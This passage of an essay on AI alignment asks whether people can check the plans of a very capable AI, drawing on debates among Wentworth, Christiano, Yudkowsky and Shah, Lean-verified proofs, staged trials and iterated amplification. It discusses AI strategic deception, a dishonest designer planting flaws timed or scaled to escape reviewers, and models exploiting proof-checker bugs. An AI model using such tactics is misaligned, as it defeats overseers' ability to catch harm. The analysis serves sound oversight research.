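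Wentworth's more basic objection is that most real problems are not in NP, a class of mathematical problems where a computer can quickly check a proposed answer. People who think checking is generally easy sometimes appeal to NP because most mathematicians believe that some problems in it are very hard to solve. But Wentworth has no idea how to write a formal test for which refrigerator best serves his own long-term values. If an AI gave him a mathematical proof that one model was best, he couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were right.

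A reader agreed about the refrigerator but thought it had little to do with computational difficulty, because nobody has turned the choice into a computation and so no amount of computing power would help. That seems right, and it limits what either side can conclude from mathematics. The operators can state parts of their request formally, such as the size of the factory or how much energy it may use, but they would have much more trouble formalizing "do nothing we would regret".

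Wentworth gives an example where even hindsight doesn't help. He imagines being one of a hundred workers who each make one part of an expensive product that works only if every part does. He makes a connector, and the product fails at launch. Finding out whether his connector was at fault would take another large and expensive investigation.

In the discussion that followed, Wentworth narrowed his claim. He argued that people can't safely hand over the job of making an AI system safe if their survival depends on a single property of the system that they can't check, even if most other properties are easy to check. His candidates for such a property include whether the system is strategically deceiving people and whether it is building another AI. A reader who thought Wentworth had misdescribed Christiano's views replied that strategic deception takes many forms, and that people can detect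 some of them and learn something about the rest from what they find. Another reader doubted this would be enough, because one undetected form could be fatal in a sufficiently powerful system.

### The fusion generator

Wentworth's 2020 story *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* illustrates the problem of unasked questions. Someone asks a future language model for a cheap, simple fusion generator to build in a garage. The person builds the generator from the model's design, finds that it works as described, and publishes the plans so that everyone can have clean power. Once the plans are public, nobody can take them back. But it never occurred to the person to ask whether anyone could easily turn the design into a bomb. The model would have truthfully answered yes, but nothing prompted it to mention the risk.

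The person in the story could have checked much harder without finding the danger, because the model had answered the question correctly and the person needed to ask a different one. Tests would have confirmed that the generator produced power, and experts looking for mistakes or sabotage would have found neither.

Honesty alone would not have prevented this, because an AI that must send only true messages, as in Nayebi's framework, could behave just like the model in the story. Adding safeguards that nobody requested would have helped, and this is the most ambitious principle on Yudkowsky's list for a bounded AI.

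One reader objected that this story is about dangerous technology reaching too many people, not about a badly aligned AI. The objection is fair, but someone deciding whether to release the plans also has to consider misuse.

Another reader thought it too obvious to mention that nothing is perfectly safe. In reply, Wentworth described an airplane with identical levers for the flaps and the landing gear, side by side. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting the landing gear until someone attached a small rubber wheel to its lever. He argued that when safety depends on the user, each use is another chance for something to go wrong, while a designer has to get it right only once. The reader replied that accident rates have probably been falling for centuries as people learn to handle dangerous technology, and could keep falling. Wentworth's argument is also weaker for a bounded task, which a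 small group can review at length and carry out once, though they would still have to think of the right questions.

People might not have to think of every question separately. In a 2022 discussion of Wentworth's post *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think*, Buck Shlegeris of the safety organization Redwood Research suggested asking the AI whether people would be happy with the results of its plan. He thought that in many cases an AI could answer correctly well before it was powerful enough to kill everyone. If so, a wrong answer would probably be deliberate. In the fusion story, asking this question might well have led the AI to give the warning.

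Wentworth had three doubts:

- Organizations might not ask.
- Nobody knew how to train an AI to consult its own knowledge of the world and report what it found, so the answer might have little to do with what it knew.
- The plan might have effects that people would never notice but would object to if they did, and a question about whether they will be happy does not cover those.

Ramana Kumar, another researcher, explained why an AI might be good at designing generators and bad at answering Shlegeris's question. Developers can train it on instrument readings and test runs, but no instrument measures whether people will be happy with a result. Another commenter suggested rewarding the AI for criticisms that convince people they would be unhappy with a plan, but noted that it might then find persuasive criticisms of good plans too.

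### Four kinds of checking

People in this dispute use "checking" to mean at least four things: recognizing success afterwards, predicting effects beforehand, finding honest mistakes, and finding deliberately hidden flaws. Being good at one of these does not make a person good at the others.

In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, alignment researcher Jan Leike explains how AI can help people catch a model's honest mistakes. If a language model writes an entire code base, people will struggle to evaluate it because they are bad at finding subtle bugs. But if a second model points to a possible bug, they can judge whether it is real much more easily than they could have found it.

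Experts can also miss a mistake for years. A reader replying to Christiano mentioned Alfred Kempe's proof of the four color theorem, which states that four colors are enough for any map. Mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years before one found the flaw. Proofs that a computer checks avoid this danger, but few engineering questions come in that form.

Christiano and Wentworth argued most directly about hidden flaws. Wentworth pointed out that it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can tell for every program whether it will stop. Christiano replied that he would return any program he couldn't judge and ask for a clearer one. Similarly, if he wants a pile of sand over six inches tall and can't tell whether a pile is tall enough, he can ask for a taller one. Wentworth thought this would work badly against an opponent, who would look for something that seemed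 clearly fine but wasn't.

Asking for a clearer version also assumes that one exists, but step 6 of Yudkowsky's argument implies that any version of the factory simple enough for people to fully understand would be too weak to matter.

Christiano also argued that security holes are hard to find but easy to confirm once found, and that supervisors will have AI systems looking for them. He asked for an example of a flaw that people struggle to confirm even after someone points it out. Wentworth replied that such cases would rarely come to light even if they were common, because nobody would recognize them. As indirect evidence, he argued that the unreliability of juries suggests jurors often can't follow a lawyer who correctly identifies a problem in the other side's case. Another reader thought juries probably go wrong mainly for other reasons.

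Wentworth's position can fairly be criticized as hard to refute even if it were false. But confirming one flaw is much easier than showing that none remain. A design with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts. If someone names a pair that interacts badly, the operators have one interaction to examine. To rule out every bad interaction between two parts, they have to account for all 499,500 pairs, and some flaws may involve three or more parts.

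The table sorts the main examples by the kind of checking they concern.

| Kind of checking | Examples where it looks manageable | Examples where it looks hard |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing success afterwards | Sudoku, websites, quantum computers, theories in physics | One connector in a failed product |
| Predicting effects beforehand | Judging a manufacturing process, in Christiano's view | The air conditioner, the fusion generator |
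| Finding honest mistakes | Software with good tests, a bug that someone points out | Kempe's proof, outsourced code |
| Finding flaws hidden on purpose | A security hole that someone points out | A person as clever as you who is trying to fool you |

Christiano's examples make a strong case that people can recognize success, and a reasonable case that they can find honest mistakes if they have good explanations and tests. Yudkowsky's examples are mostly about prediction and deception. Wentworth's examples of household goods fall partly outside the table, because owners fail to notice faults even after years of use.

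The operators can't tell whether the factory makes the right material until they build it, and they may discover a dangerous side effect too late. Before they build it, they have to predict its important effects and look for honest mistakes, including mistakes in their own request.

People checking the plan also have to look for hidden flaws unless they have good evidence that the designer is corrigible on this task. With that evidence, they would be closer to the conditions in Christiano's examples, where whoever did the work cooperates with the person checking it.

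### How capable must an AI be to mislead its reviewers?

Shah's position is between Yudkowsky's and Christiano's. He accepts that people may be unable to check the plans of a sufficiently capable AI, and asks how capable it has to be before that leads to disaster. He argues that many precautions don't solve the problem but raise the level of intelligence at which an AI could cause extinction. For example, if people carry out the plan themselves, the AI can mislead them only with a plan intricate enough to hide where it leads, and making such a plan takes a more capable AI.

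Suppose an AI without human review could cause extinction once it reached capability level D, and that review raises this level to R. Let P be the level needed for the pivotal act. Review is then enough to prevent extinction if

P < R

so the operators don't need a form of review that works against every possible AI. Yudkowsky thinks that any plan powerful enough to save the world is already beyond what its reviewers can understand, so P is above R. Below R, in his view, the AI is about as useful as a rock. Nobody has a way to measure either level, so Shah's argument gives a reason for hope without showing that review would be enough.

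Wentworth doubted that a powerful AI would need to mislead anyone. In the 2022 discussion, he compared such an AI to someone in a political dispute who knows which one or two officials make the decision and talks to them directly. Protesters who don't know which officials decide pose no threat, so the person can ignore them rather than deceive them.

Shah replied that he found Wentworth's argument more convincing for an AI running on the internet with nobody overseeing it than for one running on computers that people watch and can switch off. In the second case, he argued, a misaligned AI would have to reject easy plans, such as asking for more resources, because they would reveal its aims. If it rejects them for that reason, it is already thinking about how to deceive people. If such plans never occur to it, something in its training must have taught it to avoid them, and supervisors might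 have noticed that at the time, though he admitted that they might not be smart enough to.

The threshold argument applies less well to honest mistakes, because a designer can overlook a dangerous flaw without the great skill needed to hide one from careful reviewers. A more capable designer might make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones could be harder to find.

The argument also works best when people carry out the plan themselves. If a plan consists of a year of laboratory work, the staff see the result of each step and have many chances to ask where it is leading. With the molecular factory, the operators would load several megabytes of instructions into a machine and start it. The instructions are already too intricate for them to read, so a dishonest designer could hide something in the plan without making it more complicated. The operators could regain some of the protection Shah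 describes by building and testing the factory in stages. That would give them more chances to notice something wrong, but it wouldn't reveal a flaw that appeared only once the whole factory was running.

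## How much can proofs and tests replace human judgment?

The operators of the molecular factory can't follow its design, but they might not need to if a computer could check it for them. Mathematicians already accept some results this way. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that he published no ordinary paper because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Instead he released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

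The next day, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expresses "full confidence" in the proof, although nobody could have read it in that time.

### How a computer checks a proof

In Lean, a proof of "if A, then B" is a procedure that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Suppose a line of code applies such a procedure, *f*, to something called *a*. A small program called the *kernel* then does the following:

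1. It looks up what *f* needs, which is a proof of A.
2. It works out what *a* proves.
3. If *a* proves A, it accepts the result as a proof of B, which later lines can use.
4. If *a* proves anything else, even something very close to A, it rejects the line.

The kernel starts from a few axioms and continues until it reaches the theorem. It doesn't matter why anyone chose *f*, or how many useless steps an AI tried before finding it.

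*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The second check matters because Lean lets authors assume a statement and prove it later, so a forgotten assumption would leave a gap in the proof. Sutherland also ran checkers written independently by other people, since two programs are unlikely to share a bug. One of them, con-leche, checked about 1.5 million definitions and theorems in a little over three minutes.

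In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that he repeated the main checks on his university's computers and got the same result. Five days after the announcement, a group at Anthropic posted a version of only 76,000 lines, which six checkers also accepted.

Proof checkers can fail. In July 2026, Lean fixed a bug that could make its kernel accept a false statement (Lean, 2026). Joachim Breitner recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people had begun to wonder whether an AI would exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof, though he had not seen one do so unless asked. His own checker, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement, and that proof relies on standard set theory.

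Yudkowsky argues that people can't check a powerful plan because they can't follow it, but in mathematics people can check a proof without following it. Rubinstein, for example, had good reason to believe a theorem before he could fully explain it. He has written a 265-page guide to the proof with help from several AI systems, and the November 22 version still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. It would have made little difference if Claude had been trying to fool him, because proof checkers reject deliberate errors as well as careless ones.

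### Someone has to read the statement

The checkers show that the code proves its statement. People still had to confirm that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis. In Mathlib, it takes up one line, which concerns the points *s* where a certain function, ζ, equals zero:

if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is not 1 or any of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of *s* is 1/2

Experts had already checked this line and the definitions it uses. If Mathlib had defined ζ wrongly, the 17 million lines would have proved something about a different function. To check that Alpöge hadn't changed the statement, volunteers put Mathlib's version in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that his theorem matched it.

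Mathematicians have studied this question for more than 150 years, so they know exactly what they are asking. They have had more trouble pinning down another famous problem, which concerns Yang-Mills theory, the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. Solving it requires, in part, showing that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics. An OpenAI model produced a proof in about a million lines of Lean, and a committee of five physicists confirmed that the formal statement matches the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* (2026) reports that the committee did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

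Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist, objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026) that the official problem explicitly excludes the weak kind of existence that OpenAI had proved. No proof checker can settle whether the proof answers the official problem, and even the experts disagree about it.

An explanation can also differ from the work it describes. OpenAI released a paper and a Lean proof for its solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the paper and the Lean proof don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Such a mismatch would be much more serious for the factory, because the operators would read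 the designer's explanation and then build from the files.

### Proofs about software

Engineers can use the same kind of checker on programs. Until recently, this was too slow for most projects. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 widely available software libraries in a project with the company Theorem.

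The libraries already had *fuzz tests*, which feed a program many generated inputs and check for crashes. Claude turned these tests into statements about every possible input up to a fixed size and proved them. A separate checker called Rocq confirmed the proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the limit as 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs below that size has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could test them all.

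The work also uncovered bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* (2026) mentions one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory. Claude repaired the bugs it found and proved the new versions correct.

Each proof guarantees that a test program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. It applies to programs that do one thing at a time on one family of processors, and it assumes that a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux is accurate. It does not guarantee that the program gives the right answer, so an image decoder that quit immediately without reading the image would still meet the guarantee.

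Problems can also come from software that the proof relies on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes fuzz tests that found two bugs when run on a compression program with a Lean proof of correctness. One bug let an attacker stop the program from working, which no specification had ruled out. The other was in the software that runs Lean programs. As a commenter on Hacker News pointed out, neither bug was in the code that the proof covered, but both would still have affected users.

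### A program that meets its specification

The newsletter Computer Things gives a short example of the problem. A function called *inc* should add 1 to a number but computes *x* − 1. It is still provably correct if the only written requirement is that it takes a whole number and returns one. The newsletter's author considers wrong or missing requirements a far more common cause of trouble than bugs in the prover.

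A slightly longer example shows why adding requirements helps only up to a point. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of customers by age, and writes this specification:

*age*₁ ≤ *age*₂ ≤ … ≤ *age*ₙ

Suppose a customer wants a program to sort a list of people, and requires only that the output be in order. A program that returns an empty list meets this requirement. So the customer adds that the output must contain exactly the same people as the input. Now the program has to sort the list, but it could still erase the original file, take a week to finish, or send a copy of the list to a stranger. The customer would object to any of these and could prohibit each one, but only after thinking of it.

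Anthropic has measured how much knowing the right requirement helps a model find bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment with 21 known *logic bugs*, places where a program breaks a requirement that is often unwritten. In one set of trials, Claude Mythos 5 had to infer the requirement from the code and then reason about whether the code met it, and it found 8 of the bugs. When the researchers supplied the requirement, it found all 21.

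Some of that improvement probably came from a hint, because a rule chosen because of a known bug also shows where to look. Even so, the result fits Wentworth's view that much of the difficulty is knowing what to ask.

AI systems are also getting better at working out the rules. When models reviewed the code without being told the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Newer models remembered some of the older bugs from their training data, but on the nine bugs that no model remembered, the three models still improved, finding zero, one and five respectively. An AI assistant could therefore suggest requirements that the factory's operators had missed. The operators could judge each suggestion, but they couldn't tell from the list whether it was complete.

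### What tests add

A proof covers every case that its specification describes, while a test covers only the cases that someone tries and can give the wrong result even on those. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of AI programming, gives a model a real software problem and runs tests on its solution. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to the research group Epoch AI in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

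For the operators, accepting bad work would be a worse error than rejecting good work, which wastes effort. It is also an easy error to make, because code can pass every test and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain it. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades an AI's changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. A maintainer may care whether a change fits the rest of the project or whether anyone will understand it in five years. Few tests measure that, so grading this way requires some of the human judgment that tests were supposed to replace.

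The advantage of tests over proofs is that they run on the actual system. The fuzz tests on the compression program found a fault in software that the proof had assumed to be sound. Testing matters even more for a physical design, since every proof about it must assume some account of how matter behaves.

### A specification for the factory

The simplest safety requirement for the factory might look like this:

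for every environment in *E* and every moment up to time *T*, the factory is in none of the states in *H*

Here *E* is the range of conditions the factory might meet, *T* is how long it will exist, and *H* is the set of harmful states. The designer could try to prove that the requirement holds, and a kernel could check even a proof of millions of lines in minutes. But the operators would have to supply *E*, *T* and *H*, along with the laws of physics that the proof uses. If they forget a condition or a harm, the requirement becomes easier to prove, and a successful check won't reveal the omission.

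The set *E* would have to cover heat, moisture, dust, radiation and any chemicals the factory might touch. *H* might include making copies of itself, releasing particles that damage lungs, and producing a material that turns poisonous as it decays. Software is easier in this respect because a program mostly deals with a processor, which engineers build to follow a written manual, while no such manual exists for soil or lungs.

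The operators could make *E* much smaller by asking for a factory that works only in a sealed chamber and needs an ingredient that doesn't occur in nature. They would then need to prove that the factory stops without the ingredient, which is far simpler than proving that it is harmless everywhere. I think this is the most promising use of proofs here, but it doesn't cover the whole task, because a pivotal act has to change something outside the chamber. If the factory's products were meant to destroy GPUs around the world, *E* would have to include nearly every place where people live and work.

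### What simulations and trials can show

Before building anything, the operators could simulate the design. Simulations of individual atoms usually advance in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second, so simulating one second of the factory's operation takes about 10¹⁵ steps. Even a computer that could run a million steps per second with trillions of atoms would need about 32 years. Engineers would have to simulate small parts in full detail and use rougher models for the rest. A rough model leaves out whatever its makers think doesn't matter, and they might be wrong about an unfamiliar machine. If the designer wrote the model, the operators would also have to trust the designer's choice of what to leave out.

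The operators would learn more from staged trials. They could build one manipulator, then a row of them, then a small factory in a sealed chamber, and inspect the results each time. Before each trial, they could ask the designer to write down its predictions. They don't need to understand the chemistry to see that a part was supposed to last 1,000 hours and broke after 40. A designer with mistaken ideas about the materials would make wrong predictions, which would give the operators a good reason to stop.

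Some problems appear only above a certain size. London's Millennium Bridge opened in June 2000 and closed two days later because it swayed sideways under the crowds. When engineers tested it with groups of walkers, one span moved little until roughly 160 people were walking on it, and then the movement grew quickly. A trial with 100 people would have suggested the bridge was fine. The factory could have a similar threshold, for example if waste heat built up faster than it could escape once enough manipulators were running.

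Rare faults are also hard to detect in a small trial. Suppose each manipulator has a one-in-a-billion chance per day of failing dangerously. A trial with 1,000 manipulators for 100 days would produce an average of 0.0001 such failures, so the operators would almost certainly see none. A factory with a billion manipulators would average one a day.

Other harms appear only with time or contact with the outside world. A material might look safe for a year and break down in the fifth, or react with something that was not in the test chamber. A dishonest designer could exploit any of these differences, for example by making the harmful behavior depend on the number of manipulators or the time since startup. Every small trial would then go exactly as the designer had predicted.

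### Could anyone build it in one attempt?

Some critics, like the reader who thought even a superintelligence would need long laboratory work, doubt that the operators would receive a finished design out of nowhere. They think the AI would have to work by trial and error, which would leave prototypes, measurements and failed parts for the operators to inspect. The operators would also learn some of the science along the way, so they would no longer be like a medieval reader with plans for an air conditioner.

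Yudkowsky replies in *AGI Ruin* that an AI could learn from less evidence than people need if it were much more intelligent than they are (item 1). He adds that critics used to ask whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold without planet-sized computers (item 2). AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program, later predicted the shapes of many proteins very accurately using ordinary computing hardware.

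The protein example supports both sides. AlphaFold 2 could predict a protein's shape without new experiments, but it had learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories over several decades. Nobody has a comparable collection for molecular factories. An AI might need far fewer experiments than people would, but still enough to give the operators something to inspect.

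Recent progress in mathematics doesn't settle the matter. After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky commented that the methods behind it should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). An AI can practice on enormous numbers of proofs because a computer can test each one in minutes, whereas testing a molecular machine may take days in a laboratory. If AI systems become good at designing such machines mainly through practice, Yudkowsky's remark gives the critics some support, because people could see the results of that practice. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) raises the possibility that such ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming.

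Experimental results help only people who can interpret them. The designer would choose most of the experiments, since it knows which questions are still open, and it might never run the one that would have worried the operators. Successful tests of separate parts also provide limited evidence about how the parts will behave together.

The operators can take precautions before this argument is settled. Even if the designer could go straight to the finished factory, the operators could insist on building it in stages, hire independent laboratories to repeat the measurements, and refuse to enlarge the factory until they had an explanation for every surprise. A designer corrigible for this task would accept those terms. The main drawback is delay. If the trials take three years, other groups have three more years to build the dangerous AI that the pivotal act was meant to prevent.

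## Could the task be split into pieces small enough to check?

The operators can't understand the whole design, but perhaps they could understand any small piece of it. If they could combine many small reviews into one reliable verdict, nobody would have to understand the entire factory. *Iterated amplification*, Paul Christiano's proposal for training very capable AI, depends on splitting hard questions in this way.

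### How amplification works

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe how a person, H, could train an AI, X, to answer questions that H couldn't answer alone. Each cycle has four steps:

1. H takes a hard question and thinks of a smaller question that would help.
2. A copy of X answers the smaller question. H uses the answer to choose another one, and so on for a fixed number of rounds.
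3. H combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train X to predict the answer that H and the copies reached together. The improved X is the assistant in the next cycle.

At first X answers at random, so it gives H no real help, and X learns the simple answers that H can give alone. H can then use X's answers to work out slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers too. If all goes well, X ends up approximating the work of an enormous team of copies of H, although it may reach its answers differently.

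One of the five test tasks shows why nobody has to supply the hard answers. Let σ be a rule for shuffling 64 items, and suppose the question is where item *x* ends up after 32 shuffles. H can use the fact that

σ³²(*x*) = σ¹⁶(σ¹⁶(*x*))

and ask where *x* is after 16 shuffles, then where an item starting from that place would be after 16 more. Once X can handle 16 shuffles, it can help produce its own training answers for 32.

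In "Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts", a model trained by amplification learned five algorithmic tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question. But a hand-written program did the splitting, so the experiments don't show whether people can split real problems.

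Each step depends on an assumption:

| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Splitting | H can find useful smaller questions without understanding the whole problem. |
| Answering | X is reliable on the smaller questions, which may be unlike the ones developers care about. |
| Combining | H can tell what the answers mean when taken together. |
| Training | The new X learns to give the team's answers without acquiring aims of its own. |
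| Repeating | Small errors don't build up from one cycle to the next. |

The copies don't have to work together efficiently. If ten of them do even 10% better than one, X can still learn from them.

*Recursive reward modeling* is a variant in which AI assistants help people score work. Developers train a new AI to earn high scores, and that AI can then help people score harder work. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the result as a hierarchy of learned scorers that ultimately rests on human judgment. For the factory, assistants trained on simpler problems in chemistry and heat flow would help the operators score the design.

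### Reviewing the factory part by part

Christiano and his coauthors had reviews like this in mind. In one of their examples, H would identify the largest risks in a hundred-page design document while looking at only small parts of it. In another, H compares two plans for a public transit system by asking about usefulness, cost and possible problems. Each of these questions splits into smaller ones, down to how long passengers would wait. The operators could similarly ask about heat, materials, waste and shutdown, and keep splitting those questions until they reach ones as small as whether a single joint can bear its load.

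Reviewing parts one at a time leaves out their interactions, and a factory with 10,000 parts has

10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000

pairs. At one minute per pair, a person would need more than 400 years of full-time work. AI assistants could get through that many, but there are also about 167 billion groups of three.

Engineers limit how parts can affect one another so that there are fewer interactions to check. If each of 10,000 parts touches only six others, there are 30,000 joints to review. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) recommends a similar approach for programs that AI systems write faster than anyone can read. People would approve a fairly small number of decisions and contracts (rules about what one component can rely on another to do), and machines would check every change against them.

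Splitting the task works only if the pieces can't affect one another in ways that separate checks would miss. In the factory, every moving part gives off heat and vibration that can reach parts it never touches. Someone would have to think of these effects and then review them across the whole machine.

A bad split can also produce a wrong conclusion from correct answers. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) studied AI systems in which one model splits a question and another looks up the pieces. In one example, the task was to find the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, a Scottish earl. A capable model split this into finding his father and then his father's mother, and got the right answer. A much smaller model started with Hugh's mother instead. The lookup model correctly named her, but the system still got the final answer wrong. Across the experiments, performance depended mainly on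 the model that did the splitting.

Rechecking every answer would not have caught that mistake. It would also not have helped in John Wentworth's fusion generator example, where the person never asked whether the design could be turned into a bomb.

### A thousand answers, each 99% right

Even with a perfect split, some answers will be wrong. Suppose the review needs 1,000 answers and each has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them are right is

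0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 0.004%.

A review may not need every answer to be right, though. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026), which uses a similar formula for AI agents that pass information to one another, notes that the formula is too strict when the agents can tolerate one wrong fact. In the factory review, a false alarm about a sound part only requires a second look. If three of the 1,000 parts have real flaws and reviewers miss each flaw 1% of the time, they will find all three about 97% of the time. But this assumes the flaws are placed at random, and a dishonest designer would put them where reviewers are most likely to miss them.

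The answers may also depend on one another. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) treats the multiplied figure as only a baseline, because an AI that puts a product in the wrong tax category can then get later decisions wrong too. The true success rate can be lower than the baseline, or higher if, for example, most errors fall on the same few hard cases.

Repeating the work can repair random mistakes very cheaply. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had AI models answer each small question repeatedly until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer, the right answer wins with probability

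1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

With *p* = 0.99, the chance of getting all 1,000 answers right is 0.004% without voting, about 90% with a required lead of two votes, and about 99.9% with a lead of three. A lead of three takes roughly three times the original work.

Meyerson and colleagues tested splitting a task into small pieces on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a separate copy of GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model. Each copy was given only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. A move was accepted once it led by three votes, and the system made every move correctly.

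The researchers also threw away any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, since rambling is often a sign that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. This mattered most on a few moves where the model was unusually likely to repeat the same mistake. One move took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason.

The Towers of Hanoi is much easier to split than a design review. The researchers supplied the strategy, every step was of the same kind, and each step had one correct answer, so matching votes were easy to count. They describe this as testing *execution* rather than *insight*. In a preliminary extension, AI agents also proposed ways to split a problem and voted on them, with promising results on multiplying large numbers.

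Voting helps only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. *LEAD* (2026) reports that a model solving a puzzle called Checkers Jumping failed on larger versions even with 32 votes on every move, mainly because it could not reliably work out the position after a move. More votes also stop helping when the voters tend to be wrong in the same cases, as *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves for a simple model of voting.

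The operators could catch arithmetic slips and misread measurements by having the work repeated. They could catch some of the mistakes that recur in every repetition by asking for the same result by a different method, such as measuring a joint's strength after calculating it.

### Knowledge that doesn't fit in a piece

Wei Dai objected in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that people who see only fragments of a task can't use knowledge they are unable to put into words. Christiano had offered money for the problems most likely to make his approach fail, and *Prize for probable problems* records that he gave $5,000 for Dai's post and the discussion around it.

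Christiano proposed splitting tasks anyway and accepting the loss, which the AI might later make up by reading and asking people questions. Dai doubted this, because the AI would face the same choice between large and small pieces when it learned from those people. He thought people who saw such small fragments would be little more than "human transistors" carrying out a program, so developers might as well write the program themselves. Christiano answered that even people with very limited information can express far more than hand-written rules can, and he called Dai's objection "reasonable but not decisive".

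The wording of the smaller questions matters too. Christiano said that H should never ask an assistant only for the fastest way to make toast. H should ask for a fast way and its advantages and drawbacks, and the assistant should work out the method and its tradeoffs together. Otherwise each assistant might find the most effective answer to its narrow question, and no one would be responsible for noticing what the user would object to.

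A critic of this kind of splitting compared ordinary thinking to a meeting where someone sits quietly but speaks up as soon as a colleague suggests an idea that failed last week. When people split a task into separate pieces, each person presents a report and leaves, so the one who knows why a plan won't work may never hear it.

Researchers tested these worries on people before AI systems were good enough to take part. *Solving math problems by relay* describes a 2018 experiment in which programmers each worked on a problem for ten minutes, then handed their notes to someone new. They solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One participant recalled occasionally spending all ten minutes reading. Teams made the most progress when the notes described a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. An organizer thought the experiment settled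 little, since the difficulties might have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

The research nonprofit Ought (2020) tried splitting the evaluation of an argument. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument. The method accepted a claim only if every step seemed sound.

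Judges who saw a claim with no evidence guessed correctly for 20 of 51 claims. With two levels of argument, the method correctly classified 69% of the 49 claims Ought analyzed. Of the 11 claims it accepted, 10 were true, but it rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the results. With different cut-offs, accuracy fell to 59%, and four in ten of the accepted claims were false.

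One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The full review made it clear that they were immature adults, but the clues were scattered, and no short quotation conveyed them. In another analysis, judges wrongly accepted nine claims and had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them. The factory's reviewers would face the same difficulty, since a missing safeguard may not belong to any part they examine.

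A commenter who defended amplification never expected a few people to solve hard problems this way without further tricks, because the theory calls for far larger trees of questions. That is reasonable, but it also means that Ought's modest success is weak evidence of how a larger tree would perform.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper from the UK AI Security Institute, considers AI systems that help judge whether the next AI is safe. The paper argues that even when this judgment is split into smaller questions, some of them will still be difficult to judge, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. The factory's operators would have to decide how much a trial of one manipulator reveals about a billion of them. Splitting still helps if each question is easier to judge than the original one, but the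 institute's researchers regard it as an open question how often this is true.

The second problem is how to combine uncertain answers. If ten reviews each find the factory probably safe but all rely on the same theory of how its materials age, the operators have much less evidence than ten independent findings would provide. Bowkis and colleagues say existing methods of scalable oversight have no good way to handle this.

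### Would trustworthy assistants add up to a trustworthy whole?

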